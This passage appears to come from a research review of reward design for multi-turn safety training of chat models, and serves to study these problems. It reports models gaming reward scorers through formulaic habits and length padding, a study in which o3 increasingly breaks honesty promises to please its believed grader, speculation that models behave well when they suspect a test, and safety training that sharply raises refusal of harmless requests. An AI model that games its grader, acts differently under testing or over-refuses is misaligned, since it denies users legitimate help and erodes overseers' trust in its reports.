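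In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by branching conversations. They take a conversation up to a certain turn, generate two different replies, and continue each branch against a model that plays the attacker. They score both finished conversations for toxicity and helpfulness, and train the model to prefer the reply that led to the better-scoring conversation. Both branches are identical before that turn, so training doesn't penalize the earlier replies.

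The comparison is fair but noisy. Suppose the score records only whether the ending was harmful, and one reply leads to a harmful ending 10% of the time and the other 30%. With one continuation each, the safer reply scores better in 27% of comparisons, the riskier one scores better in 7%, and the rest are ties.

After three rounds of training, the attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% against one 7-billion-parameter model and from 50.5% to 24.0% against another. The paper's table shows the first model's score on a wrongful-refusal benchmark improving from 0.283 to 0.231, but its text describes a 5.62% increase in that model's wrongful refusals.

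### Rewarding only the final turn

Guo, Li and their co-authors chose this method partly because they expected training on the last reply alone to generalise poorly, since harm builds up over a conversation. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *SHALLOWDEFEND* because in many attacks the early messages are harmless and the dangerous request comes at the end, so a reward spread over all turns would mostly reflect the easy turns.

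Their model begins each turn with a line about what the user really wants and a decision to comply or refuse, then writes its reply. It replies to a scripted user up to seven times per conversation. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final decision is right and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. The right decision is to refuse in a harmful conversation and comply in a harmless one. The script determines which decision is right, so this version needs no judge. Another version uses a judge to score the final reply.

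Both versions made the models much safer, but over-refusal rose sharply. These are the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the share of harmless requests refused on one of two over-refusal tests:

| Model | Safe replies, before | Safe replies, decision reward | Safe replies, judge reward | Refusals, before | Refusals, decision reward | Refusals, judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
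| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 30.0% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% | 15.6% | 56.8% | 42.6% |

Ma and colleagues describe the downside as modest, which is hard to reconcile with these refusal rates. Half of the training conversations were harmless, so a model that refused everything would have earned only half the available reward. But the harmless half came from a general collection of chats, so a model could do well on it and still refuse any request that merely sounds dangerous. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by adding harmless requests that sound harmful.

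They also tried spreading the final reward over the individual turns. The model became less safe but had the lowest over-refusal of the variants, which supports their view that easy turns can outweigh the decisive one. However, their safety tests mostly measure success at the point where the attack reaches its goal, which favours a method that trains on that point.

If a user obtains most of a dangerous plan in the first six replies, the reward doesn't reflect it. The early replies may still become safer, because the model uses the same weights throughout and has no information about which message will be the last. Testing only final replies can still miss many unsafe conversations. After training by Hu and colleagues, only 2.6% of the smaller model's test conversations ended in a failure, but 32% contained an unsafe reply somewhere.

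### Escaping the hard question

Two shortcuts that came up in this work resemble ending a conversation early. The decision reward requires a reply after the decision because a model could otherwise earn full marks in a harmful conversation by writing only "refuse".

The other shortcut appeared when there was a limit on the total length of a conversation but not on each reply. The model could not control the number of turns, but it learned to write very long replies to the easy early messages until it reached the limit, so its replies to the difficult later messages were cut off or missing. This raises the model's reward if the trainer scores the last reply that fits, because that reply then answers an easy message. Ma and colleagues report no figures, but this is the closest published observation to a chat model learning to avoid the dangerous part of a conversation during safety training.

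Limiting each reply to 2,048 tokens fixed the problem. Six replies of that length use the whole budget of 12,288 tokens, so a conversation with seven could in principle still run out of tokens.

### Weighting turns by how unstable they are

To decide how much weight each turn gets, Zhu and colleagues first calculate

U = (variance of the safety scores across rollouts) × e^(−average safety score).

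Each turn then gets a weight proportional to e^U. If half the rollouts get the top safety score of 3 on a turn and half get the bottom score of −3, the variance is 9, the average is 0 and U is 9. That turn gets more than 99% of the weight, whether the conversation has 5 or 19 other turns on which every rollout is safe.

The protection is much weaker for milder lapses. If half the rollouts score 1 and half score −1, U is 1. The turn then has 35% of the weight in a six-turn conversation but 13% in a 20-turn one, so training would still reward padding.

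When the model is consistently unsafe on a turn, the variance is 0, so U is 0 too, and the turn gets no more weight than one on which every rollout is safe. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' claim that the formula also penalises consistently unsafe turns. A larger weight wouldn't help much, because GRPO learns by comparing rollouts and can't learn from a safety score that is the same for all of them.

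### Blending the worst turn with the average

In the blended reward of Hu and colleagues, each turn's score is itself a weighted sum of safety, usefulness and faithfulness, so strength in one can offset weakness in another within a single reply. With equal weights, a dangerous reply that is useful and faithful would score 0.67 out of 1, the same as a useless reply that is safe and faithful.

Their experiment includes the closest thing to a test of an aggregation rule in multi-turn safety training. When they removed the blended reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's safety pass rate fell from 55.5% to 51.1%, and its helpfulness pass rate fell from 70.2% to 65.9%. The blend as a whole seems to help, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the worst turn from the effect of the average. The pass rates also depend on scores averaged over turns, which are not very sensitive to a single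 bad reply.

Removing the stage in which the model imitates safe dialogues had a far larger effect, lowering the safety rate to 24.5%. A model's behavior at the start of reinforcement learning may therefore matter more than the rule that combines its scores.

### Who decides when the conversation ends

The table compares these training signals with one from a counselling experiment by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*:

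| Source | What earns the reward | Replies it trains | Number of replies | Shortcuts it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The final decision or reply | The last one | Scripted, up to 7 | Harm in earlier replies, refusing whatever sounds dangerous |
| Guo and colleagues | How the conversation ends | The one at the branching point | Up to 5 | Anything the toxicity and helpfulness scores miss |
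| Zhu and colleagues | Weighted average of safety and helpfulness | All | 4 on average | Diluting mild lapses, harm that every rollout repeats |
| Hu and colleagues | Worst turn blended with the average | All | 1 to 10 | Offsetting harm with usefulness in the same reply |
| Baldo and colleagues | Average preference score | All | Up to 4 | Phrases and habits that the scorer overrates |

None of these methods gives the model a tool for ending the conversation, and the trainer limits the number of turns in advance. The model therefore had little chance to end conversations early or pad them with extra turns. The absence of these behaviors from the results is weak evidence that a model wouldn't learn them if it could influence the conversation's length. The inflated replies show that a model may learn a different shortcut when it can't control the number of turns.

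Besides low harm, each of the five rewards helpfulness, the right decision on harmless requests or a psychologist's preference. This removes much of the incentive to refuse everything, although Ma and colleagues found that over-refusal can still rise a lot.

### Rising scores and worse counselling

The experiment by Baldo and colleagues is the clearest case of a conversation score that kept improving while the conversations got worse. The score measured the quality of counselling, not harm. The researchers first trained a model on single replies, either to act as a counsellor or to write short stories. The counselling reward came from a preference model trained on clinical psychologists' annotations to predict which of two replies a psychologist would prefer.

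Training ran for 200 steps, with 512 replies in each, and the reward kept rising throughout. To check whether the counselling had really improved, saved versions of the model were tested on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations. Their scores rose at first and then fell.

Their method, Dynalize, is meant to prevent this during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for suspicious habits in the replies that training is about to reinforce and can add one new penalty to a list. A judge then checks every new reply against the list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each habit it finds. A penalty is removed after a step in which no reply triggers it.

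| Reward | Counselling, best version | Counselling, final version | Stories, best version | Stories, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that wrote the penalties also graded these MindEval conversations, so it could have favoured replies without the habits it had penalised. But a different grader gave a similar result for the final versions, 3.54 without the penalties and 4.06 with them.

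The table also shows that a developer who picked the version with the highest preference score would have released one from near the end of training, while a developer who used MindEval would have stopped earlier. Stopping at the best version avoids most of the damage from reward hacking, though the model trained with penalties still did better.

Many of the habits were harmless in a single reply but became a problem when repeated. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Many replies also asked several questions at once or ended by offering two options. In the other task, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

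Most of the decline in counselling came from this formulaic style. The score for natural communication fell from 3.29 in the best version to 2.52 near the end of training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54 and ethical conduct from 4.13 to 3.98. The results therefore show that the model learned to exploit the scorer, but they provide little evidence of danger to patients.

### Training on several counselling replies

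Training on whole conversations might prevent some of this, because the scorer could penalize a model for starting every reply with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated patient and up to four replies per conversation. The preference model scored each reply in context, and every reply in the conversation received the average score as its reward.

As before, the average preference score kept rising while the MindEval score first improved and then declined, and some of the same habits returned, including the stacked questions. Evolving penalties again kept the MindEval scores high. This is direct evidence that training on an average over several turns can lead to reward hacking in a chat model, but it doesn't show that averaging caused it, since the same habits also appeared in training on single replies and no run used a sum or a minimum instead.

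In the conversations, each habit reduced the reward by 0.5 only once, no matter how many replies showed it. Suppose a habit raises the preference score of each reply that uses it by g. Using it in one of four replies raises the average score by g/4, which exceeds the penalty only if g is above 2. Using it in all four raises the average by g, which exceeds the penalty if g is above 0.5. So when g is between 0.5 and 2, using the habit in one reply lowers the reward, but using it in every reply raises it.

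They also tried to repair the preference model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies to its original 30,000 or so. In every added pair, the preferred reply lacked the habits and the other had them. Training against the repaired preference model failed in the same way, mostly through new habits. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%, so the developer could not have told from an ordinary accuracy test whether the repair had worked.

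Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked one kind of worthless answer in mathematics. Together, these results suggest that developers who penalize padding should expect another shortcut to replace it, and should keep checking for new ones during training.

### A habit or the pursuit of a score

A model that says "Okay" in 60% of its replies may simply have learned a habit, as Turner's argument about reward suggests. It probably doesn't say it because it has worked out what a preference model likes. But a model can also learn to think about the grader (whatever process scores its output) and do what it expects the grader to reward.

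*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell a learned habit from reward-seeking. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader. In one test, they taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. A model acting purely out of habit should behave much the same either way, whereas a reward-seeking model should do whatever it now believes the grader rewards.

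They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In the task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the work. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%. The difference made by the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

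Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied. In a separate experiment, training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

If a developer discovers that averaging has taught a model to pad, and switches to the maximum, a habit of padding will persist until further training removes it. A reward-seeking model might stop padding as soon as it learned of the change, but it might also stop avoiding further lapses after the first, because the maximum doesn't count them. It could also behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested for safety.

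The o3 results come from coding and honesty tasks, and Højmark and colleagues caution that the same model may think about graders in some settings and not in others. In ordinary chat, it may instead rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users. To think about graders, a chat model would need some idea of how its conversations are scored, which is much harder to guess than whether a program passes its tests.

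*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason why only some training produces reward-seeking. In its simple mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because the same reasoning about reward works in many more environments than a habit does. Even if reward-seeking is rarer at first, enough extra variety can make it dominant. By this argument, safety training on one kind of conversation should mostly produce habits, while mixing the same conversations into a large and varied training run could produce something more flexible. Because the mathematical model is so simplified, this is only a hypothesis.

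### A direct test of the three rules

A direct comparison would train three copies of the same chat model, one to minimize the sum of a judge's harm scores, one to minimize their mean and one to minimize their maximum. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the judge, the simulated users and the amount of training.

The step that takes the least compute involves no training. Researchers could generate 16 conversations for each of several hundred starting points, score them all under each rule, and count how often the winner is an early exit, a refusal or a padded conversation. These counts would replace the assumed 5% in the example with real rates and show which shortcuts the model already takes that training could reinforce. Training the model to imitate each rule's winners would then show how quickly those rates change.

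For the full experiment, the model must be able to affect how long a conversation lasts. It could have a tool for ending the chat, and the simulated users should leave when they have what they need or lose patience. Each user should also have a hidden list of information to obtain, so that researchers can measure how much users miss when a conversation ends early.

The rewards need a common scale because, over 20 turns, the summed harm can reach 20, while the mean and maximum can't exceed 1. Without rescaling, the sum might produce the largest changes just because its numbers are bigger. The training algorithm should also divide by a constant instead of each conversation's length, since length normalisation could hide the effect of the rule.

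A useful check would be to repeat the runs with only ten-turn conversations. The sum and the mean would then rank all conversations identically, so after rescaling they should lead to the same behaviour. Any difference would show how much results vary by chance.

The arithmetic makes different predictions for each rule when harm is the only thing in the reward:

| Behaviour after training | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
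|---|---|---|---|
| Length after a harmless start | Shorter | Slightly shorter | Shorter, mainly where a rare but severe lapse is possible |
| Length after a dangerous reply already in the conversation | Shorter | Longer | Little change |
| Further lapses no worse than the first | Rarer | Rarer | No direct pressure |
| Refusal of harmless requests | More common | More common | More common |

Researchers should repeat these experiments with an added reward for helpfulness, because few developers would train on harm alone. Some of the shortcuts may disappear, which would be as important a result as finding them. A judge not used in training and people with relevant expertise should both score the final conversations.

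A test needs about 700 conversations per model to detect a rise in repeated lapses from 10% to 15% with 80% power. But two training runs with the same reward can turn out differently, and testing more conversations can't make up for having only one run. Five runs for each rule, with and without a reward for helpfulness, would make 30 runs. If each run used as many rollouts as the single-reply training of Baldo and colleagues, and each rollout had ten turns, the whole experiment would need about 30 million replies, so it would be sensible to start with a small model.

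If the three rules produced the same behaviour, the rates from before training would help explain why. A model that almost never left a conversation would have given training little to reinforce, and we could infer little from the experiment about models that leave more often. If the rules produced different behaviour, researchers could train one copy of the padding model on documents that describe the grader as taking an average, and another on documents that describe it as taking a maximum. If both copies kept padding, the model would have learned a habit.
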